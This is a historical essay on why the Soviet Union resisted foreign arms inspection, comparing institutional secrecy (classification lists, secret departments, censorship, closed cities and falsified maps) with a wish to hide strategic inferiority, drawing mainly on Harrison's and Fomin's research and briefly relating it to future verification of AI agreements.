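# Soviet Secrecy and Hidden Military Weakness as Reasons for Refusing Arms Inspection

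## What inspectors were to check, and how Moscow refused

From the late 1940s to the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union rejected most proposals to let foreign inspectors check its weapons on Soviet soil. The United States and its allies asked for such checks in almost every disarmament plan they proposed. Two explanations for the refusals stand out: the Soviet state kept almost everything secret, whether or not the secret was worth keeping, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspectors would find their forces weaker, and easier to destroy, than Moscow claimed. It still matters which reason was stronger, because an agreement to limit artificial intelligence would also need checks, and a state that lags in AI, or one that hides a lead, might refuse them on similar grounds.

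### Inspectors, satellites and missiles

Verification means judging whether a party keeps an agreement. The evidence can come from data the other side declares, a state's own intelligence, or on-site inspection by foreign or international inspectors. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), shows that what inspectors were to check differed from plan to plan. The American plan of 1946 covered every phase of work on atomic energy. A Soviet plan of May 1955 would have put control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning if either side massed its forces for a surprise attack. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, inspectors were to visit the sites of tremors that might have been underground explosions. Under plans for general disarmament, they would eventually have inspected everything a modern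 army owns.

National technical means are a state's own instruments for remote monitoring, such as satellites, radars and seismographs, which it can use without entering the other side's territory. They can replace much of the work of on-site inspectors. Shearer (1985) points out in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* that satellites could count missile launchers and aircraft. But seismographs could not distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the treaties that relied on national technical means did not cover missile production.

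The weapons that mattered most were long-range bombers and, from the late 1950s, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can travel between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government that knows where its rival keeps them can at least consider a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The danger is greatest for a state whose long-range nuclear weapons are markedly fewer or more vulnerable than its opponent's, because a successful attack might leave it almost nothing to retaliate with. The Soviet Union was in this position, known as strategic inferiority, until around 1970, when it reached strategic parity, a rough equality in long-range nuclear forces. Shearer writes that by the time the two governments began to negotiate limits on these weapons, each could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable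 damage in return.

### The refusals in outline

- 1946: At the United Nations the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and the Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs while the controls took shape.
- 1955: President Eisenhower offered "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft would survey the other's territory, and Moscow rejected it on the ground that the information would help American forces aim their nuclear weapons.
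- 1959–62: The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to abolish all armies within four years and to admit inspectors everywhere once the armies had gone, and the talks that followed produced a statement of principles but no disarmament.
- 1969–79: In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) the two governments agreed on limits that each could check by national technical means, after Washington had dropped its demand for on-site inspection.
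- 1986: At a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building in Europe, the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections.
- 1987: Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, Moscow opened nuclear missile sites to American inspectors and gained the same right in return.

Moscow did not refuse all inspection before 1986. SIPRI cites a count in which six of nine Soviet verification proposals involved some intrusive form of monitoring, compared with 20 of 22 American ones. In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union was the first to suggest unmanned seismic stations on each country's soil. It also moved from accepting no inspections to accepting three a year, while the United States lowered its demand from 20 a year to seven. SIPRI warns that the two sides were much further apart than these numbers suggest,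 and they never closed the gap.

The Soviet Union had not always been the side that refused inspection. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, recall in *Verification* that a Soviet draft treaty of March 1928 provided for international on-site inspection wherever there was well-founded suspicion of a breach. Washington's instructions for the same round of talks had ruled out any inspection by foreign bodies or individuals. Moscow risked little by offering inspection under a treaty that most Western states were sure to reject, but the American instructions show that the Soviet Union was not alone in disliking foreign inspectors.

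### "Control without disarmament"

The lasting dispute was over the order of steps. Baruch's plan of 14 June 1946 put controls first. An International Atomic Development Authority would take charge of atomic energy in stages, and the United States would yield national control of its own work at each stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out how to verify compliance. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Kokeyev and Androsov write that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American superiority. They also concede that Soviet diplomats wanted to keep their country free to catch up in atomic research if Washington refused a ban.

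A year later the Soviet Union added an International Control Commission with its own inspectors and a right of access to atomic mines and plants. On paper, it did not object to inspectors as such. But it still demanded that the bombs be eliminated before inspections began, and it held to that order for decades.

An inspector who checks a limit on bombers has to learn how many there are and where they are based. That information can serve as a list of targets if the owner keeps the bombers, but it soon becomes worthless if they are about to be scrapped. On this reasoning, inspection does less harm the more disarmament goes with it, and inspection with no disarmament is espionage by agreement. Khrushchev stated the Soviet position at the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959: "we are against control without disarmament". He argued that as long as states kept some of their weapons, each would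 fear attack by what the others had left, and none could disclose its military secrets without harming its own security. Total disarmament would remove the difficulty, he said, because then "States will have nothing to hide from each other" and the controllers could go wherever they liked.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador at the test-ban talks, similarly complained that the Americans wanted to argue over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods.

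SIPRI judges the Soviet fear of espionage partly justified, since arms control monitoring uses the same methods as military intelligence, and data that one government office uses to confirm compliance can help another aim missiles. The weak point in the Soviet position was that Moscow promised full inspection only once all armies had been abolished, which hardly anyone in the West expected to happen.

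### Why Washington wanted the starting stocks

The Americans objected to the Soviet order of steps because inspectors who may watch only the destruction of weapons cannot tell how many remain. According to US State Department records of the 1957 talks, the Soviet side had proposed a first cut of 15 per cent in armaments with only partial inspection. The American delegation replied that it could not know what 15 per cent represented, because it did not know how many arms the Soviet Union had. Suppose a state owns 1,000 bombers, declares 600, and destroys 90 of them in front of foreign witnesses. It has cut its declared force by 15 per cent, as agreed, but its rival now believes it faces 510 bombers when it actually faces 910. The error becomes more dangerous as disarmament goes on, because a hidden reserve that hardly matters among thousands of weapons could decide a war once everyone else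 has none. Time's *The Old Songs*, a report on Khrushchev's 1959 speech, gave the Western view that any disarmament agreement without an ironclad control system was meaningless and dangerous.

The two positions clashed in September 1961, when John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, tried to agree on a joint statement of principles. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), Zorin wanted strict control of every step of disarmament but insisted that any control beyond those steps was intelligence gathering. McCloy acknowledged that inspection could cause problems for both countries but saw no justifiable reason to give it up.

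The Soviet side then accepted the whole American draft except for one sentence, which would have required inspectors to confirm both that the agreed cuts took place and that the forces each side retained stayed within the agreed levels. McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*, advised the president to drop the sentence. They reasoned that refusing the text over one sentence would look like a pretext, and that McCloy could restate the American position in a separate letter. He did so on 20 September. Zorin answered the same day that his government was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments".

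The goal of the statement, which the United Nations published, was a world in which states kept only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order. Inspectors would have unrestricted access, without veto, to all places as necessary for effective verification. The two governments agreed on this access but still disagreed on whether inspectors could count the weapons that a state had not yet given up.

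Unequal access to information hardened both positions. Shearer observes that Soviet analysts could follow American forces through congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and the trade press, and that an American government could hardly have built a forbidden weapon in secret. Soviet negotiators therefore had little to gain from a right to inspect. The American government had to negotiate with a country that published almost nothing about its forces, and it needed two thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty.

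### Two explanations and what each predicts

The official argument was coherent, but any armed state could have made it, and it does not explain why the Soviet Union found inspection so much harder to accept than the United States claimed to.

One explanation for the refusals is institutional secrecy, meaning standing rules, offices and habits that keep facts hidden whether or not they are worth hiding. Shearer writes of a Soviet "obsession with secrecy". Kokeyev and Androsov, who had worked inside the system, describe a distrust of on-site inspection that Western insistence had provoked and that then hardened into "a stable bias". If institutional secrecy was the main reason for the refusals, Soviet officials would have concealed harmless facts as well as dangerous ones, including facts that Western intelligence already had and facts that would have made the Soviet Union look strong. They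 would have kept them from their own colleagues as well as from foreigners. Above all, the refusals would have continued much as before when the Soviet Union grew strong, and ended only when new leaders changed the rules.

The other explanation is that Soviet leaders refused inspection to hide that their long-range forces were smaller and more vulnerable than they let the world believe. Inspectors would have deprived them of the political benefit of seeming strong, and might have given the United States the knowledge it needed for a disarming first strike. Khrushchev certainly cared about seeming strong. In the same 1959 speech he recalled that opponents had attributed earlier Soviet disarmament plans to weakness, and declared that it was now absurd to talk of Soviet weakness. Thirty years later Kokeyev and Androsov wrote that the strategic balance of the 1950s and 1960s had not favoured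 their country, which made it "only logical" to refuse inspectors who would gather intelligence while nobody disarmed. If this is the main explanation, the refusals should have been firmest when the gap was widest, and resistance should have eased after parity around 1970. Moscow should also have objected more to inspection that revealed the numbers and positions of weapons than to a visit to the site of a tremor or a post at a railway junction.

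Both explanations can be true, since a secretive state finds it easier to hide weakness and a weak one has more use for secrecy. They can be told apart mainly in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the Soviet Union was still secretive but no longer militarily inferior. Even then the evidence is ambiguous, because American satellites could already count Soviet launchers and aircraft by the time parity came. A Soviet concession in those years may mean that Moscow felt safer, or only that it had less left to conceal.

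Other motives may have played a part: a wish to hide violations, the pursuit of propaganda by both sides, and fear that foreign visitors might weaken the regime's hold at home. Propaganda in particular makes the public record hard to interpret. In *The Role of Disarmament in Soviet Policy*, Kolkowicz (1964) asked whether disarmament was a means or an end for Moscow, and the same doubt applies to American demands for inspection. When the SALT talks turned to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, President Nixon told his negotiators to raise on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed a ban. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known that the condition had little or no chance of being accepted. SIPRI concludes that some of the American insistence on inspection and some of the Soviet resistance to it were posturing of this kind, and that nobody can say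 precisely how much.

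## Classification, censorship and the KGB

The Soviet Union had offices, ledgers and police dedicated to secrecy. The easiest way to see how they worked together is to follow one fact, the monthly output of an aircraft factory, from the shop floor to the point where it was no longer passed on. Historians could not trace information this way until the Soviet archives opened, and much of what they now know comes from the work of Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick.

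### The path of a production figure

A Soviet bomber factory was known publicly by a number instead of a name. In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison traces this practice to 1927, when officials drew up a central list of 56 defence plants. Over the following years, the plants' old names, locations and products disappeared from the press.

A clerk handling a figure had to know whether it was secret. The Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, issued lists of what counted as a state secret, including lists in June 1947, April 1956 and September 1966. A ministry could add its own entries if the security police agreed. The lists were themselves state secrets, as Harrison points out in *Accounting for Secrets* (2013). They are still hard to find. In *The history of secrecy in the context of wars* (2026), the Russian economist Dmitry Fomin describes asking a state scientific library for them and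 learning that it had none.

The clerk then chose a grade. "Top secret" was for state secrets, whose loss could harm the country as a whole, and the most sensitive papers carried a further tag such as "of special importance". "Secret" was for matters whose loss would harm only one agency. Disclosing a state secret or losing one through negligence was always a crime, while a lapse with a lesser secret might bring only an administrative penalty. In 1973 a police lieutenant in Vilnius went drinking and lost an informer's file, which gave the informer's real name and address. Local officials wanted to charge him with losing a state secret. Officials in Moscow ruled that the file was only an administrative one, so he was fired but not tried.

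Once the typist has made a fixed number of copies, she records on the back of the last page how many there are, where they are going, who wrote the text and who typed it. The report now belongs to the factory's secret department, which became known as the first department in 1965. From the 1920s every state enterprise and office had a secret department. Party members staffed these departments, and the security police, which became the KGB after Stalin's death, supervised them. The factory's department enters the report in a ledger of outgoing mail, an approved courier takes it to Moscow, and the ministry's secret department enters it in a ledger of incoming mail. Outside working hours the report stays in a sealed safe. Important offices counted their secret papers on the first of every month, and at least two officials had to sign the count. When the report is no longer needed, the department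 destroys it or sends it to an archive, and records that it has done so.

A named person was therefore answerable for every sheet at all times. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet telegraphed a secret instruction to a factory manager who was away, and the town's party secretary took it for safe keeping. Five years later someone asked where the telegram was. The secretary said he had handed it over, but he had no receipt, and the manager, by then a junior minister, swore that he had never seen it. Investigators spent two more years on the case and reported it to Stalin's chief of staff, but they never found out who was to blame.

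Other parts of the government had no automatic right to the bomber figure. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, found that arms managers in the 1930s refused to tell the defence ministry what its weapons cost to make, saying this was a military secret, even though the law tied the price the ministry paid to that cost. In August 1948, while preparing the national budget, the Finance Ministry asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many labour camp prisoners and guards it had to pay for. The Interior Ministry refused, saying that too many people in the Finance Ministry and the banks would learn the number.

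### Who could read it, and who could print it

The KGB decided who got the clearance needed to read classified reports. The best data come from Soviet Lithuania, whose KGB archive is open to researchers. In 1979 about 14,000 people there, roughly one per cent of public employees, had clearance for the highest grade of secrets. At the ten or so most sensitive workplaces, about a quarter of the staff had some kind of clearance. The KGB turned down around seven per cent of candidates, although managers must already have thought most of them safe.

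The KGB had little evidence to work with. In December 1972 its office in the town of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior posts although its files contained compromising evidence against them. Harrison counted 128 separate items of such evidence, and only three concerned anything the person had recently done. The rest were things like a landowning parent, a relative abroad or a wartime record. Recent behaviour that could count against someone included going to church, voicing anti-Soviet views and meeting foreigners without permission. In *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, Harrison and Zaksauskienė compare the KGB to a market regulator, but one that enforced secrecy, monopoly and discrimination, whereas Western regulators try to make markets open and fair.

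If a journalist learned the bomber figure and put it in an article, the censor would remove it. The censorship office, Glavlit, was founded in June 1922, and by about 1930 its staff checked nearly everything that Soviet citizens could read in print or hear on the radio. The tsars' censorship had employed 46 censors in 1917. According to Fomin, Glavlit had 6,027 in 1939, and a Soviet science journalist who defected in 1966 put its staff at 70,000 or more. Harrison tested how well the censorship worked by searching some 600,000 digitised Russian books for the word "Glavlit". It appears often in the 1920s, drops to almost nothing in 1931, and is practically absent from the late 1930s until the late 1980s, because the censors also removed mentions of their own office.

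The censors were less thorough with other secrets. In 1938 a new head of Glavlit reported that the press had published 2,428 secret facts in the previous two years. Newspapers had revealed the positions of 195 garrisons, most of the country's hydraulic works and power stations, and its capacity to make synthetic rubber, nitrogen and methyl alcohol. The army had moved some of the exposed units at considerable expense. The secret police then removed 44 of the 144 people at Glavlit's head office. The new head had reason to blame his predecessors, so the total may be inflated, but the list shows that secrecy already extended beyond weapons to ordinary industrial capacity. It later covered even the existence and position of towns.

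### From the underground to the 1947 decrees

Harrison traces the system to the Bolsheviks' habits before 1917, when they were an illegal party and survived by telling each member as little as possible. They called this *konspiratsiia*, which he translates as "conspirativeness", and kept to it after taking power. A Politburo resolution of 1927 required officials to disclose secret matters only to those who absolutely needed to know. Nobody had a right to information, and access required temporary permission from someone higher up. In March 1950 the head of the party's disciplinary commission could still tell his staff, "All our work is secret."

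Secrecy would have mattered less in a country with private business. In 1914 the Russian state owned about eight per cent of the empire's productive wealth. By 1937 official statistics credited state and cooperative enterprises with 99 per cent of output, so nearly all economic information was now about the government. Stalin's government also published less and less. The first five-year plan, in 1929, filled four volumes, the second filled two and the third filled one. The 1946 plan took up six newspaper pages and the next plan took up three.

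The 1947 decrees came near the end of this tightening. On 9 June the government issued a new list of state secrets and a law against disclosing them or losing papers that contained them. Spies already faced the most severe penalties, so the law was aimed at careless officials. Fomin (2024), in *The myth of Leviathan*, a critical review of Harrison's book, notes that both offences had carried up to ten years in prison since November 1943. But the new law raised the penalties without warning, and Harrison used this as a natural experiment, reading the labour-camp administration's correspondence to see how officials behaved before and after the change.

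The location of every camp was a state secret, but a camp commandant had to tell the railway where to deliver his supplies and the State Bank whose account to debit. Under the new law, he could go to prison for giving out either piece of information. Commandants complained in writing to their superiors, which made the superiors share the risk. The superiors set up working groups with other ministries, which debated solutions for years and adopted none. The camps kept trading by improvised means, though more slowly until the fear wore off. In March 1948 the government issued instructions for handling papers marked "secret" and "top secret", but classified the instructions "top secret", so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they might go to prison for breaking.

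Such penalties made over-classification the safe choice for an official, though this is an inference from the penalties, and nobody has measured how often officials made that choice. If the factory clerk marked the bomber figure too low and it got out, he might have disclosed a state secret, whereas marking it too high made more work for other people, who had to sign for the report, lock it up and find someone cleared to read it. A higher grade carried a heavier penalty for losing the paper, but that risk passed to the next person once he signed the ledger. American rules warned against excessive classification, while Soviet officials seldom discussed the subject and did so only in secret.

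Some evidence points the other way. When the Supreme Court sent the KGB a draft of its own secrecy list in the winter of 1956–57, the KGB struck out a few items and lowered the classification of others. It also added one item, which made all correspondence about handling secret files secret. In *Secrecy*, a study of the defence industry under Stalin, Harrison found that officials were curiously careless with some secrets and concluded that only the threat of severe punishment protected others.

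### A third of the files

To find out how much work secrecy caused, Harrison sorted 1,003 of the Lithuanian KGB's management files from 1954 to 1982 by keywords in the archive's detailed inventory. The largest group, 34 per cent, consisted of ledgers, inventories, receipts and certificates of destruction whose only purpose was to keep track of other secret papers. Files on police work made up 20 per cent, those on foreigners 10 per cent and those on counter-insurgency 8 per cent.

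Tracking papers made up such a high share partly because they were secret too. A ledger of secret letters had to be listed in the next inventory, and that inventory in the one after it. If a third of all paper was for tracking, there was one page of accounting for every two pages of business. In some offices the proportion was higher. When a department of the Lithuanian KGB changed hands in June 1965, the two officers signed for about 1,400 pages of documents in files and 13 mail ledgers totaling 2,600 pages.

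Harrison cautions that the 34 per cent is a share of files, not of working hours, and that the KGB may have thrown away other kinds of paper more readily than its ledgers. The KGB may also have followed the secrecy rules more scrupulously than, say, the Ministry of Light Industry, where it enforced the same rules. Harrison estimates that the burden was about ten times as heavy as a comparable one on the American government in 2010. This compares a small Soviet police force in the Cold War with a whole government decades later, so it can show only that the Soviet burden was unusually large.

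Harrison calls the extra work a secrecy tax because it fell on every transaction, though it brought in no revenue. The idea belongs to his wider argument about state capacity, a government's ability to take decisions and get them carried out. Åslund (2023), an economist who reviewed *Secret Leviathan*, sums up Harrison's "secrecy/capacity tradeoff" as a curve in which capacity first rises with secrecy and then falls. A little secrecy helps a government by keeping opportunists and troublemakers away from its business. Beyond some point, the delays and ignorance that secrecy causes outweigh this benefit. The Soviet Union was well past that point. On this account, Stalin accepted the loss of capacity because more secrecy still made his regime safer.

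Åslund doubts the rising part of the curve. He argues that the Nordic countries have practised extreme openness since the eighteenth century and have the most capable governments in the world. His objection does not affect the falling part, which is the part that matters for the Soviet Union. On Harrison's account, secrecy was costly for the country but sensible for its rulers, who would have seen a proposal that reduced it as a threat to the regime even if it saved money.

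### What the leaders did not know

Secrecy also kept facts from Soviet leaders. By Leonid Brezhnev's time most members of the Politburo, the party's highest committee, could not see the defence budget. A military source in the 1980s said that four men knew the true figure, and Mikhail Gorbachev later thought that only two or three had known it. Harrison concludes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defence-industry official and arms negotiator, that nobody knew it. The government claimed to have spent 17.1 billion rubles on defence in 1980. SIPRI estimated 48.7 billion and the CIA estimated 94 billion.

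The Soviet government began concealing its military budget in 1930, when it wanted to join disarmament talks in Geneva and decided to support its diplomats by lying about its fast-growing military spending. It went back to true figures in 1936, after the talks had failed. It began lying again around 1960, during arms control talks with the United States, and because those talks never quite ended, there was never a good moment to stop. In the 1930s, at least, the government was hiding its growing strength. Neither habit nor fear of looking weak explains the 1930 decision, though habit helps to explain why the later concealment lasted almost thirty years.

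In November 1986 the party's Central Committee decided to publish military spending and the size of the forces. Officials tried to add up the spending, but their total was too small to be believed because weapons prices left out subsidies hidden throughout the economy. Publishing it would have cast doubt on the Soviet claim to equal the United States. Several agencies, including the KGB, argued for delay, and in August 1987 the leadership postponed publication for two or three years. Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion rubles in May 1989, but Western experts did not believe it.

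### Fomin's case for secrecy

Fomin rejects most of Harrison's explanation. The 1920s were the most open decade, with the government publishing statistical yearbooks from 1922 and running four statistical journals. He argues that they should have been the most secretive if the habits of the underground had produced Soviet secrecy, because the men who had lived underground were then in charge. The government began to restrict the publication of statistics in the early 1930s, after Japan had occupied Manchuria and Soviet military spending had risen from 2.3 per cent of national output in 1930 to 8.2 per cent in 1932. Publication resumed in 1956–57, when the country had bombers and then missiles that could reach the United States. Britain and Germany also stopped publishing their statistics in the Second World War. In Fomin's view, the Soviet Union differed because it stayed mobilised for war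 for a quarter of a century.

Fomin's best evidence is about why harmless facts might be worth hiding. In the summer of 1943 German bombers attacked the car factory at Gorky. The wheel shop lost 305 of its 323 machines and the chassis shop lost 1,788 of its 1,799. Fomin says these were the only shops in the country that could stamp wheels and chassis in large numbers for trucks, guns and aircraft. German intelligence had learned about Soviet factories from captured engineers. He writes that the planners of such raids used facts as dull as the course of a water main or the material of a factory roof. Since nobody could tell which fact the enemy would need, the sensible policy was to classify as many as possible.

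Fomin adds that the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States in building an atomic bomb and about twelve behind in strategic bombers, and that this lag made it vulnerable and gave it another reason to conceal its forces. He sets out to explain secrecy by war, but his account also supports the view that Moscow hid its forces because they were weak.

The timing supports Fomin. What the Soviet government published roughly followed the military danger, and the underground habits Harrison describes cannot explain the change of course in the early 1930s. But published statistics were only the final product of the secrecy system. The secret departments date from 1922, in the decade Fomin considers open, and Harrison finds that the way officials handled secret files hardly changed from 1927 to 1991. The danger of war determined how much the censors let through, but the system for keeping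 secrets remained in place even when the danger was low. In the 1960s, after the easing Fomin describes, the number of clearances at Lithuania's most secure workplaces grew by about ten per cent a year. Higher defence spending explains part of this growth. Harrison also found that officials kept old products classified after adding new ones to the list.

The threat of foreign bombing also doesn't explain why the Interior Ministry hid figures from the Finance Ministry, or why Politburo members could not see the defence budget after the Soviet Union had drawn level with the United States. Fomin's rule sets no limit on secrecy, because it is based on what an enemy might gain from a fact and leaves out what the state loses when its own officials cannot use it. The Gorky raid shows that censorship could do little once the enemy held people who had worked in the factories.

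Fomin's politics are a reason for some caution. In both articles he defends the Russian government's decision to withdraw statistics during its war in Ukraine, and the earlier one includes pages on Churchill's debts and wine bills. His chronology does not depend on his politics. Fomin and Harrison are closer on one point than the tone of the review suggests. In a passage that Fomin quotes, Harrison writes that it matters little whether Soviet secrecy came from one-party rule or from outside pressure, since the leaders did not distinguish the survival of the country from the safety of the regime.

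### What an inspector would have asked people to do

Moscow let no foreign inspector into an aircraft factory during the 1950s, so what would have happened on such a visit can only be inferred from the secrecy rules. If an inspector had asked how many bombers the factory made last month, the director could not have answered without disclosing a state secret, an offence under the 1947 law even when it was accidental. The secret department could not have shown the inspector its ledgers because he had no clearance, and he was unlikely to get it when Soviet citizens were refused clearance for having relatives abroad. His interpreter and driver would each have needed the KGB's permission to talk to him, or the meeting could have counted against them later. He would then have sent his report to an international body, where Glavlit could not censor it.

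To accept inspection, the government would therefore have had to sign a treaty, take certain facts off the secrecy lists or exempt the people who disclosed them, and give the secret departments new instructions. The KGB would have had to authorise the kind of contact it existed to prevent. Inspection would also have been politically difficult, because foreigners would have learned things about Soviet forces that ministers in Moscow were not allowed to know. These obstacles were the same whether a factory was building a hundred bombers or two. They would have made officials resist visits to railway junctions as well as bomber bases, and they gave Soviet negotiators good reason to refuse even where the country had nothing to fear from what inspectors would find.

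Soviet secrecy rules did not make inspection impossible, because the leaders had made them by decree and could change them the same way. In the 1987 INF Treaty they agreed to open nuclear missile sites to American inspectors, more than a year before Gorbachev replaced the official defence budget with a much larger figure.

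## Closed cities and falsified maps

Besides hiding figures, the Soviet government left whole towns off the map, barred foreigners from a quarter to a half of the country, and had its cartographers draw roads and rivers in the wrong places. These practices would have made it harder for inspectors to locate a site, travel to it and recognise it on arrival.

### Towns with a postal number

The physicists who designed the first Soviet atomic bomb worked in the town of Sarov, which was removed from public maps and renamed Arzamas-16. Arzamas was an ordinary town elsewhere, and the number was a postal code. According to *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a reference work on nuclear arsenals, ten secret nuclear cities had code names of this kind, each taken from a city 50 to 100 kilometres away. The address allowed mail to reach Sarov but misled anyone who used it to locate the town.

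Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the closed cities copied the physical isolation and deliberately obscure language of Stalin's labour camps. A fence surrounded each town, and residents showed a pass at a guarded checkpoint whenever they went in or out. Outsiders needed permission to visit, even if they had family there. In March 1954 a decree turned five nuclear settlements into towns with proper names, such as Seversk and Ozersk, but the government still left them off its maps.

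The inhabitants were scientists, engineers, factory workers and their families. They lived better than most Soviet citizens and did not have to serve in the military. In return they lived behind a fence and followed rules about how they worked and what they could tell outsiders. According to the Nuclear Museum, the authorities in Arzamas-16 distrusted typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand and used code words such as "zero points" for neutrons. Officials also erased the residents from the census. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* quotes Nadezhda Kutepova, who was born in Ozersk but whose birth certificate and passport give her birthplace as Chelyabinsk. If a stranger asked about such things, she was supposed to break off the conversation and leave.

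Nobody has a firm figure for how many people lived in closed cities. The geographer Michael Gentile, in *Baltic Worlds* in 2010, put the total at "several millions", with more than 100,000 in Seversk alone. Wikipedia's *Closed city* gives about 1.5 million people in the 42 closed cities that Russia acknowledged after the Soviet collapse, and mentions about 15 more that Russia may not have acknowledged. The lower figure covers only Russia and depends on an official list that, as Siddiqi points out, grows and shrinks when the government changes its definitions.

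The United States had also kept Oak Ridge, one of its atomic towns, off maps during the war. Gentile considers the Soviet case extreme because the hidden towns were so large and stayed hidden for so long.

### Where foreigners could go

Most of the cities closed to foreigners were publicly known. Perm and Omsk, for example, appeared on ordinary maps, and Soviet citizens could live there, but the Soviet government kept foreigners out. In 1966, about 50 of the 187 Soviet cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants were closed to foreigners, according to the CIA's *Soviet Restrictions on Travel by Foreigners* (1966).

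The restrictions began with a diplomatic note of 16 May 1941, which the American ambassador, Steinhardt, cabled to Washington. Later notes changed the list of closed areas, and the CIA estimated how much of the country each note closed.

| Date of Soviet note | Share of territory closed to foreigners |
|---|---|
| May 1941 | 41% |
| January 1952 | 50% |
| June 1953 | 28% |
| August 1957 | 29.4% |
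| August 1959 | 26.5% |
| July 1966 | 23% |

These percentages make the country look more open than it was. An embassy official who wanted to visit an open area beyond the outskirts of Moscow had to give two working days' notice of his route, stops and means of transport. The authorities could then declare the area temporarily closed or say that the hotels were full. If they let him go, they had time to have him followed. A 1960 review covered every trip that Western embassy staff had made in the previous 18 months. They had seen less than 1 per cent of the country, although about 75 per cent was officially open. Even with perfect visibility on every journey, they could have seen less than 5 per cent.

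The largest change came in June 1953, three months after Stalin died. The military balance had hardly shifted, so the change of leaders explains the opening better than any gain in military strength. But the new leaders gave up little, because the notice rule still let officials control what visitors saw.

CIA analysts could not explain several of the closures. In 1966 Moscow opened most of the Buryat republic in Siberia but kept a strip along Lake Baikal closed. The analysts knew of no military site there, only a forest reserve and sable farms. This looks like secrecy for its own sake, although the analysts may have missed something. A government with real secrets also has a reason to close a few empty places. If Moscow had closed only the districts with missiles, the list of closed districts would have shown where the missiles were. The analysts did try to use the list that way, and wondered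 whether the pattern of new closures in the west marked sites for defensive missiles.

The United States also had restrictions. A 1952 law barred visitors from communist countries unless the Attorney General exempted them, and National Geographic (2018) reports that only 33 Soviet citizens received an exemption in 1953 and 1954. After Moscow relaxed its rules, Washington was accused of being the one behind an Iron Curtain. On 3 January 1955 it let more Soviet visitors in but closed parts of the country to them. *Papier-Mache Bars*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from that week, reported that 27 per cent of the country was closed and called the measure silly and ineffective. According to Slate's *Cold War Map Shows Areas Prohibited to Soviet Travelers* (2013), the closed areas included most ports, coastlines and weapons plants, as well as industrial centres and several cities in the segregated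 South.

President Eisenhower chose to mirror Soviet policy (Library of Congress, 2017), and each country left about 70 per cent of its territory open to the other's citizens. Washington also hoped that the American restrictions would push Moscow to open more territory. At first this failed, and the Soviet closed area grew slightly in 1957. American proposals in 1957, 1958 and 1961 to abolish or reduce closed areas on both sides did not end the restrictions.

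The two sets of rules differed more in practice, because a Soviet official who could not visit an American port could still buy a government map of it. *Inside the Secret World of Russia's Cold War Map Makers* (Miller, 2015) quotes a US Geological Survey historian whose colleagues used to tell a story that a man from the Soviet embassy got the first copy of the new National Atlas when it went on sale in 1970.

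### One country, three kinds of map

No American could buy a comparable map in Moscow. Every Soviet map for ordinary users, whatever its scale, came from a single map of the whole country at 1:2,500,000, according to *Maps for Ordinary Consumers versus Maps for the Military* (Postnikov 2002). At that scale one centimetre represents 25 kilometres, and enlarging the map does not add any streets. In the 1970s the mapping service deliberately distorted the base map by redrawing it on a projection that introduced random errors. Alexey Postnikov, a Russian cartographer who had been a Soviet surveyor, told Miller that the aim was to stop anyone from reconstructing the real geography. Miller also writes that Stalin gave the scheme's inventor a State Prize. Stalin died in 1953, so either that story concerns an earlier scheme or one of the dates is wrong.

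In September 1988 Viktor Yashchenko, head of the Soviet civilian mapping agency (GUGK), admitted to the newspaper Izvestia that Soviet cartographers had falsified nearly all public maps for 50 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow to Place Nation on Right Road After Faking Maps* gives the fullest account of what he and his colleagues acknowledged. The cartographers had moved roads and rivers by miles, shifted cities, raised mountains and shrunk lakes. They had left landmarks off city maps, switched street names and printed wrong house numbers. They had also distorted the scale of most maps so that nobody could measure distances. On the main tourist map of Moscow, only the city's outline was partly right, and the CIA produced the only accurate street guide to the capital.

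Stalin put map-making under the NKVD, the security police of the time, in the late 1930s. The Los Angeles Times attributes the decision to his expectation of a German invasion, while Yashchenko, in Time's *Which Way to Lenin's Tomb?*, blames the "spy mania" of the period. The two motives are hard to separate because Stalin's police then treated foreign spies and domestic opponents as one enemy.

Engineers could not use tourist maps to build railways, so GUGK made a better series for them. Postnikov, who worked in the civilian mapping service, told Miller that these maps were accurate enough for construction but left out anything that would help an enemy. From 1963 civilian users also had their own coordinate system. The entry *Pulkovo 1942 / CS63 zone X3* in a public register of coordinate systems shows that the system used the Soviet reference frame of 1942 and served for land records and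 engineering surveys. It was safe to hand out because its grids started from different origins, which the government kept secret.

Suppose two villages lie 10 kilometres apart, at 500 and 510 kilometres east on the true grid. A civilian grid that subtracts 37 from every eastward figure puts them at 463 and 473. They are still 10 kilometres apart on that grid, so an engineer can use it to plan a road between them. But a missile aimed using the civilian figures as if they were true would miss by 37 kilometres.

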